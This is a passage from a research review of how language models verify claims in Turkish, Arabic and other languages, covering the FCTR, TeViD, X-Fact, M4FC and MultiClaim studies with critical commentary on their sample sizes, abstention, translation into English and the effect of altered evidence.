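Researchers have looked more closely at what a model learns from labelled claims in Turkish. In *Cross-Lingual Learning vs. Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, Cekinel, Karagoz and Coltekin (2024) collected FCTR, a dataset of 3,238 claims from Teyit, Doğruluk Payı and Doğrula, dating from 2016 to 2023. Fact-checkers had rated 2,780 of the claims false and only 203 true. Because so few were true, the study used two smaller versions of the dataset, one with 297 false claims and the other with 797, and included all 203 true claims in both.

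Cekinel and colleagues examined whether a Turkish newsroom needs Turkish training data or can use English data instead. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 models (2023) on about 3,000 true and false claims from Snopes, an American fact-checking site, and tested them on Turkish claims. In some runs, they also put a few labelled Turkish examples in the prompt. They compared the results with those from fine-tuning on 400 or 800 Turkish claims, and from a simple program that uses only counts of words and word sequences, not facts about the world.

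| Macro-F1 on Turkish claims | 500-claim version | 1,000-claim version |
|---|---|---|
| Always "false" | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2 70B, trained on English claims | 0.527 | 0.521 |
| The same, best result with Turkish examples in the prompt | 0.585 | 0.560 |
| Best Llama 2 model trained on Turkish claims | 0.649 | 0.642 |
| Word-counting program trained on Turkish claims | 0.714 | 0.671 |
| Llama 2 13B, trained on Turkish claims with fact-checkers' summaries | 0.890 | 0.828 |

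Training on a few hundred Turkish claims helped more than training on 3,000 English ones, though the best Llama 2 model on the larger version was trained on both. Adding more Turkish claims helped unevenly. The smallest Llama 2 model scored 0.566 after training on 50 claims, 0.576 after 200, 0.649 after 300 and 0.632 after 400.

The word-counting program has no way to check whether a claim is true, yet it beat every Llama 2 model that was given the same claims without summaries. The wording must therefore give clues to the verdict, as it does in X-Fact, which makes it hard to call this task fact-checking. Llama 2 70B did better on the English claims, scoring 0.826 against the word counter's 0.695. Cekinel and colleagues suggest that the models had learned more useful knowledge in English, which fits the training view. But the English models were also trained on about seven times as many claims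 as those trained on the smaller Turkish version.

The test sets had only 50 and 100 claims, a tenth of each version of the dataset. With 50 claims, an accuracy near 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so chance could explain both the gap between the word-counting model and Llama 2 and the apparent jump between 200 and 300 training claims. The study's comparison of claims about Turkey with claims of wider interest is equally inconclusive, since the 13-billion-parameter model did worse on the Turkish claims and the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better on them.

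### Turkish: TeViD, with and without a search for evidence

*Turkish Multimodal Video Fact-Checking* (Açıl, 2026) reports a larger test and directly compares searching with fine-tuning. Its dataset, TeViD, contains 2,097 claims about videos: 1,151 from Teyit, 731 from Snopes that were machine-translated into Turkish, and 215 that are synthetic. All the test claims come from Teyit, of which 124 are true and 234 are false.

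Both of her systems use Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, and neither processes the video directly. A second model describes eight frames in a paragraph, speech recognition transcribes the sound, and all later steps depend on these two texts.

The first system is an agent that looks for evidence. In one test, the claim was that genuine footage of a sandbank had been filmed in the Red Sea. The agent first compared the claim with the description of the video and found no conflict, since nothing in the footage identified the sea. It then asked where the sandbank was and searched the web in Turkish and English. The pages it found placed the sandbank on Dongshan Island in China. After two follow-up questions, the agent answered "false". It can go through up to three such rounds before it must decide.

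Teyit had already published the answer to every test claim, so an ordinary search could have found it. Açıl therefore blocked fact-checking sites by domain and by traces of them in web addresses. A later review found that the agent had not selected or downloaded any page from such a site.

The second system is a fine-tuned model that classifies claims as "true" or "false" without searching. Its input is the claim and the video's title, date, description and transcript. Açıl divided the test claims into five parts, trained the model on four of them (286 claims) and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until she had tested it on every claim. The counts below are calculated from her published rates.

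| | True claims recognised | False claims recognised | F1 for "true" | F1 for "false" | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "false" | 0 of 124 | 234 of 234 | 0 | 0.79 | 65.4% | 0.40 |
| Same model, no training or search | 43 of 124 | 204 of 234 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 69.0% | 0.61 |
| Agent that searches | 64 of 124 | 182 of 233 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 68.9% | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuned model | 76 of 124 | 196 of 234 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 76.0% | 0.73 |

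Searching did not change accuracy. The agent recognised 21 more true claims than the untrained model but also accepted more false ones. The fine-tuned model did better than the agent, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Açıl then removed the description, transcript and date from both training and testing, leaving only the claim. The fine-tuned model's macro-F1 fell only from 0.729 to 0.721. She concludes that the model "mostly learns from how Turkish fact-checked claims are written". Her result, based on 358 claims, confirms what the word counter's results suggested on 50.

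The agent wrongly accepted 51 false claims, and in every case it had gathered evidence and answered at least one question. One claim presented old footage of a flood as current. The agent found pages dating the flood to 2019 but accepted the claim because the video did not contradict it. It also rejected a true claim about a railway line that runs through a building in China, although its own search had confirmed the station. In both cases, the search found relevant evidence and the model failed to use it, so better search alone would not have prevented these errors. A larger model might well do better.

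The agent's explanations were also poor. Of the 358 explanations, 290 were not in Turkish, and only 56 cited the evidence the agent had been given. An editor could not have published most of them, even where the verdict was right.

The translated and synthetic claims were used only for training, not in the test. Açıl added them because Teyit publishes few confirmations. Her first batch of translated claims was entirely true, while nearly all the Teyit claims were false, so a model could have learned to label translated Turkish as true. To prevent this, she translated a similar number of false claims. With the balanced batch added, the fine-tuned model's macro-F1 was 0.726, practically the same as before.

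The 215 synthetic claims are short statements that a model wrote about genuine news clips, so all are true. When Açıl added them along with 792 more Teyit claims, all false, macro-F1 fell to 0.647 and the share of true claims recognised fell from 61% to 31%. The verification model had learned to recognise where a claim came from. Because she added both groups at once, her experiment can't show how much of the decline was due to the synthetic claims alone.

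### When the answer is already published

A published fact-check can get into a test through the model's training data, through a search, or because the researchers supply it. The test then no longer shows how the system would handle a claim that nobody has checked.

FCTR's highest scores are an example of the last. The summaries that raised Llama 2 13B's score to 0.890 came from the fact-checkers' own articles and condensed their findings, so the model only had to recognise whether a summary supported or rejected the claim. The result shows that the model could read Turkish well enough to do that, but no newsroom has such a summary when a claim first appears.

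Leakage through training is harder to rule out. X-Fact has been public since 2021, and Singhal and colleagues warn that some of their models may have been trained on it. Cekinel and colleagues raise the same concern about complete fact-checking articles. Such leakage could distort comparisons between languages, because a model's training data probably includes more copies and discussions of a Snopes article than of one from Doğrula. Leakage would then raise English scores more than Turkish ones, making the gap look wider than it is for new claims.

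Açıl tested whether Qwen2.5-7B had memorised the claims by measuring how easily it could predict their wording. Memorised text should be easy for a model to predict. The Teyit claims were harder to predict than a set of claims the model could not have seen, which suggests that it had not memorised them word for word. It may still have learned from a differently worded article that a story was false. In the Arabic study, Gemini 1.0 Pro accepted so many false claims that exposure to published fact-checks can't have helped it much.

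Blocking fact-checking sites, as Açıl and the CheckThat! organisers did, is the right way to test how a system handles new claims. The block is imperfect, since an ordinary news site may have repeated Teyit's finding. It also makes the test unlike daily work, where an earlier fact-check is often the best evidence available and a good system ought to find it. A newsroom needs separate scores for claims that have already been checked and claims that haven't.

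### Whether to fine-tune on local claims

Fine-tuning on local claims raised scores in nearly every comparison in this section, including with 286 to 400 Turkish claims, with 2,191 Arabic claims, and for most of the languages Shcharbakova and colleagues tested. It is also inexpensive, and any established fact-checking desk has a few hundred labelled claims of its own.

Where researchers checked, most of the gain came from the wording of the claims. Wording may help decide which posts to look at first, since rumours often have a recognisable style. But it doesn't help with a false claim in sober official prose, or a true one that sounds absurd, such as the railway through the building. It may also fail on claims that a fact-checker has not yet rewritten. Turkish claims in X-Fact can end in *iddiası* ("the claim that"), which fact-checkers use in headlines but people don't use in their posts.

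The mix of claims also differs between testing and ordinary use. Cekinel and colleagues point out that most texts in ordinary use are factual, while fact-checkers' collections contain mostly false claims. Suppose a desk runs TeViD's fine-tuned model on 1,000 incoming claims, of which 100 are false, and the model makes errors at the same rates as in the test. It would catch 84 of the false claims, but it would also call about 350 of the 900 true ones false. About four out of five of its "false" verdicts would therefore be wrong, even though its accuracy in the test was 76%.

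### Why these scores do not measure the gap with English

None of these studies soundly tests the same claims in two languages. FCTR comes closest, because Cekinel and colleagues also translated its Turkish claims, but its tests are too small to support firm conclusions. CheckThat! used different claims, verdicts and evidence in each language. Açıl reports an accuracy of 68.9% for her agent and cites 79.6% for the English system she adapted. But the English system used GPT-4o-mini and a different dataset, and she rightly declines to compare the two results directly.

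Comparing languages on unmatched claims can be misleading, as results from Singhal and colleagues show. Across five languages, models did better the less internet content a language had. GPT-4o, asked directly, scored 67.8% in Tamil and 42.0% in Spanish. They suggest that scarce text may be of higher quality. A simpler explanation is that the Spanish claims were harder to label. In the Tamil set, 93% of the claims had originally been rated plainly true or false, compared with 54% in Spanish. Many of the Spanish claims had been rated "partly true/misleading", so a model had to guess whether the researchers had counted them as true or false.

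The models are also old or small. Llama 2, GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are several generations behind those on sale in December 2026, and TeViD, though published in November 2026, relies on a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024. Failures by such models are weak evidence against the view that the gap is small. But the faults in the datasets don't depend on the model. A newer model that scored 90% on the 771 Arabic claims would still do worse than a program that always answered "false".

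## Claim verification across many languages, with and without translation into English

Several studies have tested the same models on claims in ten or more languages. Most give the models no evidence, so they measure what a model retained from training and how readily it gives a verdict. That readiness varies so much between models that it can determine which one scores best.

### How abstention changes a ranking

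The largest of these studies, *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (June 2025), combined X-Fact with newer claims from fact-checking sites, for a total of 61,514 claims in 30 languages. Of these, 23,215 are in English, 1,857 in Arabic and 1,754 in Turkish. The researchers asked five models to label each claim "true" or "false", or to answer "no verdict" if they could not decide.

GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73.3%, but declined to classify 43.0% of the claims. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so the accuracy must refer only to the claims that the model did classify. On that basis, the published rates give these results for every 1,000 claims:

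| Per 1,000 claims | Accuracy when it answers | No verdict | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 430 | 418 | 152 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.4% | 166 | 579 | 255 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 104 | 572 | 324 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.6% | 256 | 406 | 338 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.4% | 367 | 338 | 295 |

GPT-4o drops from first place to third when the five models are ranked by the number of correct verdicts, behind an older model and a much smaller one. However, it gives by far the fewest wrong verdicts.

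Which ranking matters depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose each right verdict saves a desk one hour, and each wrong one costs it c hours:

hours saved = right − c × wrong

If each wrong verdict loses the desk one hour (c = 1), GPT-3.5 Turbo saves 324 hours and GPT-4o saves 266. If c is 2, GPT-4o saves 114 hours and GPT-3.5 Turbo saves 69, while Llama 3.1 8B loses the desk 76. GPT-4o saves more time than GPT-3.5 Turbo once c exceeds about 1.6, but above about 2.7 even GPT-4o loses more time than it saves. A wrong verdict that reaches readers is surely worse than losing 2.7 hours, so none of these models was fit to give verdicts without a person checking them.

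Accuracy over answered claims is also flawed because each model's abstentions determine which claims it is scored on. One false claim in the dataset, in Turkish, was that over the past 50 years Turkey's economy had grown twice as fast under single-party governments as under coalitions. GPT-4o gave no verdict, and the other four models called the claim true. Abstaining was the better response, but it also removed a hard claim from GPT-4o's score.

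In the study, GPT-3.5 Turbo was wrong on 49.9% of Serbian claims, 46% of Arabic and 41.9% of Polish, compared with 17.1% of German and 12.5% of Dutch. The study then used a regression to separate the effect of language from other features of a claim, such as its age and original rating. The odds of a correct verdict were still only 0.43 times those in English for Arabic, 0.50 times for Italian and 0.58 times for Polish.

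A shortage of training text may contribute to the Arabic result, but it is a poor explanation for the Italian and Polish results, because both languages have plenty. The claims also differ between languages, and a regression can adjust only for recorded features. It can't fully account for a claim about the Italian budget being harder to check than one about a celebrity's death.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was right on 79.8% of claims that appeared after its training data ended, compared with 66.1% of earlier ones. The researchers suggest that models judge partly by tone and plausibility, which would work on new claims as well as old ones. A different mix of verdicts could also explain the gap. The earlier claims came from X-Fact, whose makers had removed the sites with the most lopsided verdicts, whereas the newer claims came from a general feed of fact-checks, so more of them may be false.

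All five models did worse on claims stated as facts than on claims expressed as opinions, which is the finding in the paper's title. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy was 58.2% on facts and 77.1% on opinions. But GPT-3.5 Turbo also sorted the claims into these two groups, and it labelled as an opinion a German claim that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV and therefore came from a laboratory. The researchers accepted 48 of the 50 labels they checked, but this is reassuring only to readers who share their idea of an opinion.

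### Confidence and model size

In *Scaling Truth*, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) focused mainly on abstention. They tested nine models on 5,000 claims in 47 languages, using only claims that fact-checkers had rated plainly true or false. Because about 91% of the available claims were false, they oversampled true ones. The final set had 2,033 true claims and 2,967 false ones, so always answering "false" would score 59.3%.

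Three of the four prompts imitated an ordinary user. They repeated the claim and asked, in the claim's language, "Is this true?", "Is this false?" or "Is this true or false?". The fourth told the model in English to act as a professional fact-checker. Two people read each free-text answer and counted it as a verdict only if it was unequivocal. An answer such as "probably false" counted as an abstention.

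Llama 2 7B, the smallest Llama model in the test, gave a clear verdict on up to 88% of claims, depending on the prompt. It was right about 60% of the time, hardly better than always answering "false". GPT-4o was right up to 89% of the time, but gave a clear verdict on fewer than 40% of claims. Qazi and colleagues liken this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the psychological finding that the least competent people tend to overrate themselves. The pattern persisted when they compared only claims that every model had answered, so large models skipping the hard claims does not fully explain it.

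The comparison with human overconfidence is loose, because how often a model gives a clear verdict depends on its style of answering as well as its confidence. One model may write "this is false" and another "this is probably false" when both are equally confident, and developers influence such habits in training. Model size alone does not determine the results either. OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers, gave a clear verdict on 72% of claims and was right on 84% of those. The researchers tested it only with the fact-checker prompt because it cost $88.75 per 1,000 claims, compared with $2.22 for GPT-4o and less than ten cents for Llama 2 7B.

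Qazi and colleagues worry about small newsrooms because they are likely to choose cheap models, which gave wrong answers most firmly in this test. Those prices date from November 2024, and the finding may not hold for the cheap models of December 2026, since Llama 2 dates from 2023.

The study reports a third score, "abstention-friendly accuracy", which counts every abstention as a success, so a program that abstained on every claim would score 100%.

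Language made a modest difference to accuracy. Among the four languages with the most claims (English, Portuguese, Spanish and Hindi), accuracy over answered claims was significantly lower in Portuguese and Hindi than in English, by up to 4.3%. Models also gave fewer clear verdicts in all three other languages than in English. In Portuguese, Llama 2 7B gave a clear verdict on 82% of claims but GPT-4 on only 27%, so an editor using GPT-4 would have gone without a clear verdict more often than they received a wrong one.

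The region a claim was about made a larger difference. Qazi and colleagues tested 1,000 claims about the Global North, broadly the richer countries, and 1,000 about the Global South. Half the claims in each set were true. Five models were 6.2% to 12.1% less accurate on the Southern claims. GPT-4o's drop of 3.9% could be due to chance. The larger models also gave 22% to 28% fewer clear verdicts on the Southern claims, while o1-preview gave 12% fewer.

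Comparing performance by region and by language helps to separate two possible effects of limited training data, weaker reading and missing knowledge. Fact-checkers in Kenya, Nigeria and India publish partly in English, so some claims from the Global South are in a language that models read well. If performance drops more by region than by language, that suggests models lack knowledge of local events. An English-language fact-checking desk in Nairobi would then face some of the same problem as an Arabic-language desk in Amman.

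### M4FC: similar scores in English and other languages

*M4FC* (Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych, 2025) comes closer to changing only the language. Its dataset pairs images with claims from 22 fact-checking organisations, in ten languages including Arabic and Turkish. The models received every claim in English in one setting, and in its original language in the other, where the dataset had enough claims in that language. The images and the facts at issue stayed the same.

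The two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, did about as well in the multilingual setting as in English. Of the three open models, InternVL2.5-8B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision did markedly worse in the multilingual setting, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B did slightly better. These results support the small-gap view, and they come from 2024 and 2025 models, none of which is especially powerful.

The support is weaker than it appears because much of the multilingual test is in English. The dataset has 4,982 images and 6,980 claims, which implies that about 2,000 claims exist in both English and another language and about 3,000 only in English. If the test set has the same mix, three fifths of its claims are identical in both settings. A model that lost 10 points on the claims in other languages would then lose only about 4 points overall.

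A model might also recognise the true claims by their style. In most of the languages, fact-checkers had published only false claims about images, so Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o write true ones from the date, place, people and event in each article. These synthetic claims average 109 characters, compared with 77 for the real ones, and name more people and places. When the researchers used only real claims, English scores changed by at most 3 points. They could not repeat this check in Arabic because they had no real true claims in that language.

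The models' performance in each language did not follow the amount of text available in it. GPT-4o-mini was weakest in Turkish, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did poorly in Spanish and Tamil. The commercial models did best in Telugu, which has far less text online than Spanish. But the Turkish material comes from 52 articles, and only part of it is in the test, so a few claims could have put Turkish last.

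Geng and colleagues also supplied evidence from reverse image search, which finds web pages showing the same picture. They excluded fact-checkers' pages and anything newer than the claim. The evidence raised every system's overall score, most of all for the models that struggled with other languages. However, the open models' gains were uneven, and in some languages the evidence made them worse. No model reached a macro-F1 of 80% with or without this evidence, so a model could score similarly across languages without being reliable in any of them.

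### A small trained model against larger ones

*When Scale Meets Diversity* (July 2025) presents a smaller model as an alternative to bigger ones. It compares XLM-R, an older model with 270 million parameters, with three open models of 7 to 12 billion. XLM-R reads a claim and its evidence and picks one of X-Fact's seven labels, rather than generating text. The researchers trained it on 19,079 claims in 13 languages.

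| Macro-F1 on X-Fact, out of 100 | Languages seen in training | Same languages, other sites | 12 unseen languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, fully trained | 57.7 | 47.6 | 43.2 |
| XLM-R, only its output layer trained | 51.4 | 40.8 | 41.3 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, prompted with evidence | 14.8 | 16.1 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on claims alone | 16.9 | 11.1 | 11.7 |

Mistral Nemo had the best score of any prompted model, and fine-tuning raised the best score of the larger models by only about two points. The most useful result for a newsroom is that XLM-R kept about three quarters of its score in languages for which it had seen no labelled claims (last column), so a desk without a large archive could perhaps borrow training data from others. In the Turkish FCTR results, local claims helped more than English ones, but XLM-R learned from 13 languages rather than one, which may explain the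 apparent conflict.

The larger models may have scored lower partly because of how they give their answers. XLM-R can only return one of the seven labels, but the other models have to write one. A scoring program may not recognise what they write, as with Mistral Nemo's Arabic replies in the same group's other study. The larger models also favoured the most common labels. Fine-tuned with evidence, Qwen 2.5 labelled 39.5% of claims correctly but had a macro-F1 of only 15.9. In the training set, 39.4% of claims are labelled "false".

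The researchers also trained the models differently, adjusting every parameter of XLM-R but only a small added set in the larger models, which takes less computation. They note that XLM-R also won when they trained only its output layer. That result is surprising because mBERT, a comparable model that Gupta and Srikumar trained in full, scored 41.9 on the main test and only 16.2 on claims from other sites. Such a large difference between similar models needs confirming before a newsroom relies on it. XLM-R may also have learned from the wording of claims, as models did in the Turkish tests.

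### Models released in 2026

All the models above date from 2024 or earlier except Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from early 2025. For current models, the easiest multilingual figures to find come from MMMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects and 14 languages other than English. *Section 6*, an online summary of test results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), reports that the model averaged 92.67%.

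Interfaze's *Multilingual Q&A*, a vendor's page about its own model, lists scores separately for 14 languages, which helps because an average can hide a weak one. The model scored 83.9% in Yoruba, 89.8% in Swahili, 90.5% in Arabic and 93.0% in Portuguese. On exam knowledge, this one current model shows little difference between Arabic and the major European languages, but a clear drop in Yoruba. Turkish is not among the 14 languages, and neither is English, so the gap with English cannot be calculated from these scores alone.

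Multiple-choice exam scores are also weak evidence of how well a model checks facts. Exam answers appear in many textbooks and on many web pages in other languages, while the evidence needed to check a claim about a provincial governor's decree last week may be on one page or none. Picking the right option from four also doesn't show that a model can recognise when to decline an open-ended question.

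The error rates of GPT-3.5 Turbo don't reliably indicate how 2026 models perform. Da Silva and Eicher's comprehension test and the confidence test of GPT-6 Luna are more relevant, and both showed gaps in 2026 models. It is still unsettled whether the gap in verdicts has narrowed, and by how much.

*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) proposes a method for closing the gap between languages in models' factual judgements. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) tests models' own knowledge in all 25 languages of X-Fact. X-Fact's claims date from 2020 or earlier, so leakage is a particular concern with current models. A convincing test would need new claims that are the same in each language and include enough true ones.

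### Translating claims before judging them

If a model works best in English, an obvious remedy is to translate the claim first. Singhal, Shao and colleagues (2024) tested this on 15 languages from five families in *A Comparative Study of Translation Bias and Accuracy*. They gave models 600 X-Fact claims per family, without any evidence, and asked for one of five labels, from "true" to "false". The models judged each claim in the original language, after translating it into English themselves, and after Google Translate had translated it. When a model did its own translation, it gave its verdict in a new chat where it saw only the English text.

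| GPT-4o, share of claims labelled correctly | Original language | Own translation | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance (French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese) | 30.8% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| Slavic (Serbian, Russian, Polish) | 33.2% | 32.5% | 26.8% |
| Turkic (Turkish, Azerbaijani) | 26.5% | 25.0% | 23.5% |
| Indo-Aryan (including Hindi and Bengali) | 25.0% | 30.0% | 26.2% |
| Georgian | 4.7% | 21.8% | 21.2% |

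The researchers conclude that judging claims in the original language works better for languages with plenty of text, and that translation helps for those with little. The Georgian results are the least trustworthy, though they seem to support this conclusion most strongly. The Georgian set has 120 claims for each of the five labels, so random guessing would get about 20% right. GPT-4o got 4.7% right, and Llama 3.1 405B got none. A model that knew no Georgian would still guess some labels correctly, so a score of zero suggests a fault in the prompts, the labels or the scoring. With translation, both models scored only about as well as random guessing.

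For the other families, GPT-4o's own translations made little difference to its scores, apart from a gain of 5 points in the Indo-Aryan languages. Google Translate lowered its scores by about 6 points in the Romance and Slavic languages. An automatic quality check rated Google's translations from those two families the lowest, well below its translations from Turkish and Azerbaijani. One would expect the opposite for French and Spanish, so something may have gone wrong with those translations.

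Translation quality can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 405B's own translations were rated as highly as GPT-4o's, but its score still fell with translation, from 31.8% to 22.5% in the Romance languages and from 36.0% to 20.7% in the Slavic ones. Some of the claims may have been in the model's training data in their original languages, and translating them could have removed that advantage. The experiment can't test this. Some of the published counts for other models also don't add up to 600 claims. Even the best scores were low, with five labels to choose from and no evidence provided. These results, from 2024 models, suggest only that translating claims into English doesn't always improve verification.

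In a newsroom, translation often happens together with claim normalisation. M4FC tests this combination by having models read a screenshot of a social media post and write its claim in English. Geng and colleagues checked 50 results from Gemini 1.5 Flash and found 38 accurate, nine incomplete because the model lacked background knowledge, and three wrong because it missed sarcasm. GPT-4o-mini's F1 fell from 71.9% to 61.7% when it judged claims extracted this way by a model instead of the fact-checkers' own versions. Most of the studies in this section start from claims that fact-checkers have already worded clearly, so they avoid this loss.

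### Translation when the model has evidence

In November 2026, Shah tested two small models from 2024 on 190 claims in each of four languages. She gave the models the fact-checkers' articles as evidence, with the verdicts removed. For Greek and Romanian, she also tested the models on claims that GPT-4o-mini had translated into English.

| Accuracy with good evidence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
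|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0% | 58.4% |
| German | 70.5% | 63.7% |
| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% |
| Greek, translated into English | 64.2% | 51.1% |
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| Romanian, translated into English | 50.5% | 42.6% |

Translation into English raised Llama's score by about 39 points in Greek and 33 in Romanian. Qwen, which had done better in the original languages, gained only 4 and 8 points. Translation therefore seems most useful for a model that is weak in the original language. Shah calls it a stopgap because neither model reached its English score.

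The experiment's most reliable comparison is between an original claim and its translation, because the claim stays the same. Comparisons between languages are less reliable because each language had its own claims, with 181 refuted claims in English and 109 in German. Qwen did better in German than in English, which also does not fit a steady decline in performance from languages with more text to languages with less.

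It is also unclear what the accuracy figures measure. Shah writes that she counted only refuted claims and accepted only the answer "refuted". But Llama's 70.5% in German is 134 of the 190 claims, more than the 109 that were refuted. The score may be the share of all claims that the model called refuted, whatever the right answer was. In any case, the data contain no true claims, and a program that always answered "refuted" would have beaten both models in English, Greek and Romanian.

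Translation made Llama more likely to reject claims, but it is unknown whether it made the model better at telling true claims from false ones. The same doubt applies to the gains from reasoning in English about X-Fact's Arabic claims. Llama's low score in Romanian may also reflect caution, since the model could answer "not enough evidence". The accuracy figures do not distinguish a model that gives that answer from one that calls a false claim true, though an editor would treat the two quite differently.

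Shah's own marking of Llama's explanations gives some independent support for a real difference. She gave 15 explanations in each language a mark out of 25 for reasoning, use of evidence and freedom from bias. The averages were 17.7 in English, 17.5 in German, 15.5 in Greek and 12.4 in Romanian. The samples are small and had only one human rater, but the marks do not depend on how often the model answered "refuted".

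The paper describes translating the claims but does not mention translating the articles. If Llama was still reading the articles in Greek and Romanian, its gains are remarkable, because they would mean that it could use those articles once the claim was in English. The language of the claim would then be a bigger obstacle than the language of the evidence. A desk could easily test this by translating only the claim, then only the article, then both.

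### Altered evidence

Shah also damaged the evidence in four ways: deleting sentences at random, deleting the sentences most relevant to the claim, changing details in the most relevant sentences, and replacing sentences with unrelated ones in the same language. She applied each method to either 40% or 70% of the targeted sentences.

Replacing details in relevant sentences with false ones did by far the most harm. Llama's accuracy in English fell from 80.0% to 22.1% at the milder level, compared with 55.8% when relevant sentences were deleted. In German it fell from 70.5% to 30.5%, compared with 49.5% after random deletion and 66.8% after unrelated sentences were added.

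Some of the answers counted as errors are reasonable. Suppose an article says a photograph shows a flood in 2019, which refutes a claim that the flood happened last week. If somebody changes the article's date to last week, a careful reader with no other source would accept the claim. If they delete the date, "not enough evidence" is the right answer. Shah had told the models to base their verdicts on the documents supplied, so a drop in accuracy partly shows that they followed instructions. Altered evidence is still a serious risk for a newsroom, because anyone spreading a false story can also publish a false source for it.

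Shah writes that the gap between languages widens as the damage becomes more severe, but Llama's results for changed details show the opposite. With good evidence, Llama scored 62 points higher in English than in Romanian. At the more severe level, where the English evidence was false, its English accuracy was only 16.8%, so its lead over Romanian could not have exceeded about 17 points.

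## Finding evidence and searching the web in other languages

Most of the tests described so far either supplied the model with evidence or had it work without any. In practice, a system has to find evidence itself, first among existing fact-checks and then on the web. The claim's language can affect both searches.

### Matching a claim to an earlier fact-check

To match texts by meaning, a program uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers called a vector. Developers train the model so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, whatever their language or alphabet. In the invented measles vaccine example, the Turkish post and the Arabic fact-check share no words, but their vectors should be similar.

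The usual measure of closeness between two vectors a and b is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the products, and dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The program can compute the vectors of all its fact-checks in advance. When a post arrives, it computes one new vector and ranks the stored ones by their similarity to it.

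The nearest fact-checks usually include some that only share the post's topic. For example, a post about a withdrawn measles vaccine is also close to fact-checks about measles vaccines and autism. A language model therefore compares the post with each candidate in a second step and discards those it classifies as irrelevant. This step can't recover relevant fact-checks that the first step missed.

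*Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Pikuliak et al., 2025) tested how well seven open models filter out irrelevant fact-checks in 20 languages, including Arabic but not Turkish. The researchers took 40 posts per language from MultiClaim and paired each with the ten most similar fact-checks in the same language. Another 8,000 pairs matched a post with a fact-check in a different language. Human annotators found 16% of the 16,000 pairs relevant, so a program that rejected every pair would have an accuracy of 84% but a macro-F1 of about 46 out of 100.

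| Macro-F1, out of 100 | Same language | Different languages | Same language, translated into English | Different languages, translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ 104B, with a task description | 83.2 | 79.1 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Mistral Large 123B, with examples | 82.5 | 80.5 | 81.6 | 78.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reasoning step by step | 80.7 | 75.2 | 81.0 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with examples | 47.8 | 42.2 | 64.2 | 56.9 |
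| Average of the four large models, all prompts | 74.1 | 69.2 | 76.9 | 70.7 |
| Average of the three small models, all prompts | 66.7 | 62.7 | 71.3 | 65.9 |

The best models filtered well even when the post and the fact-check were in different languages. The prompt could matter more than the language. Llama 3.1 8B scored 47.8, barely better than rejecting everything, when its prompt included examples, but 71.8 when told to translate both texts into English first.

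Scores were about 4.5 points lower on average when the post and the fact-check were in different languages. Vykopal and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of handling two languages at once, but the same pairs still scored 5 to 6 points lower than the others after Google had translated both texts into English. They were probably harder for some other reason, perhaps because the researchers had drawn them from each post's 100 nearest fact-checks instead of its ten nearest.

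In about 65% of a sample of 420 of the models' wrong answers, the model had accepted a fact-check because it covered the same topic as the post, often COVID-19 or vaccination, or quoted the same person. An editor would then see a fact-check attached to a claim it does not address.

### Language bias

In a second study, presented in March 2026, Vykopal and colleagues used the same pairs to examine language bias, the tendency of models to do better in languages with plenty of text. They tested six open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families. This time they also translated the instructions into each language and compared the scores with those from English instructions.

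When prompts were in the local language instead of English, scores for pairs in a single language fell by only 0.5 points on average. They fell by 4.0 points when the prompt was a bare question, but rose by 2.0 when it also described the task. Qwen3 14B lost 9.2 points with the bare question, while Gemma 3 27B did better in the local language with every kind of prompt. In Arabic, the average change ranged from a loss of 13.2 points for Llama 3.1 70B to a gain of 9.5 for Gemma 3 12B.

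The loss was largest in Burmese, averaging 24.8 points for Qwen3 14B. This was partly because some replies contained no readable label. Across all models and prompts, 9.3% of replies to Burmese instructions had this problem, compared with 0.6% for Arabic.

These gaps show the effect of the instructions' language, not how well the models read the posts, and a newsroom can avoid that effect by writing its instructions in English. The scores with English instructions are more relevant to how well the models read the posts, and they were not highest in English. Averaged over the six models, macro-F1 was 75.6 in Arabic, 71.2 in English, 66.8 in Burmese and 57.9 in Polish. Five of the six models scored higher in Arabic than in English, and the average was higher in Burmese than in Polish, although Polish has far more text online.

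Each language had its own 40 posts and its own share of relevant pairs, so the scores don't establish that the models read Arabic better than English. The scores also give little support to the researchers' conclusion that most models perform best in English.

### Retrieval bias

The 2026 study also introduces the term "retrieval bias" for a system's tendency to return certain fact-checks more often than others, whether or not they are relevant. Vykopal and colleagues looked for it in the first step, the vector search, using 1,239 pairs from MultiClaim, each consisting of a post and its fact-check.

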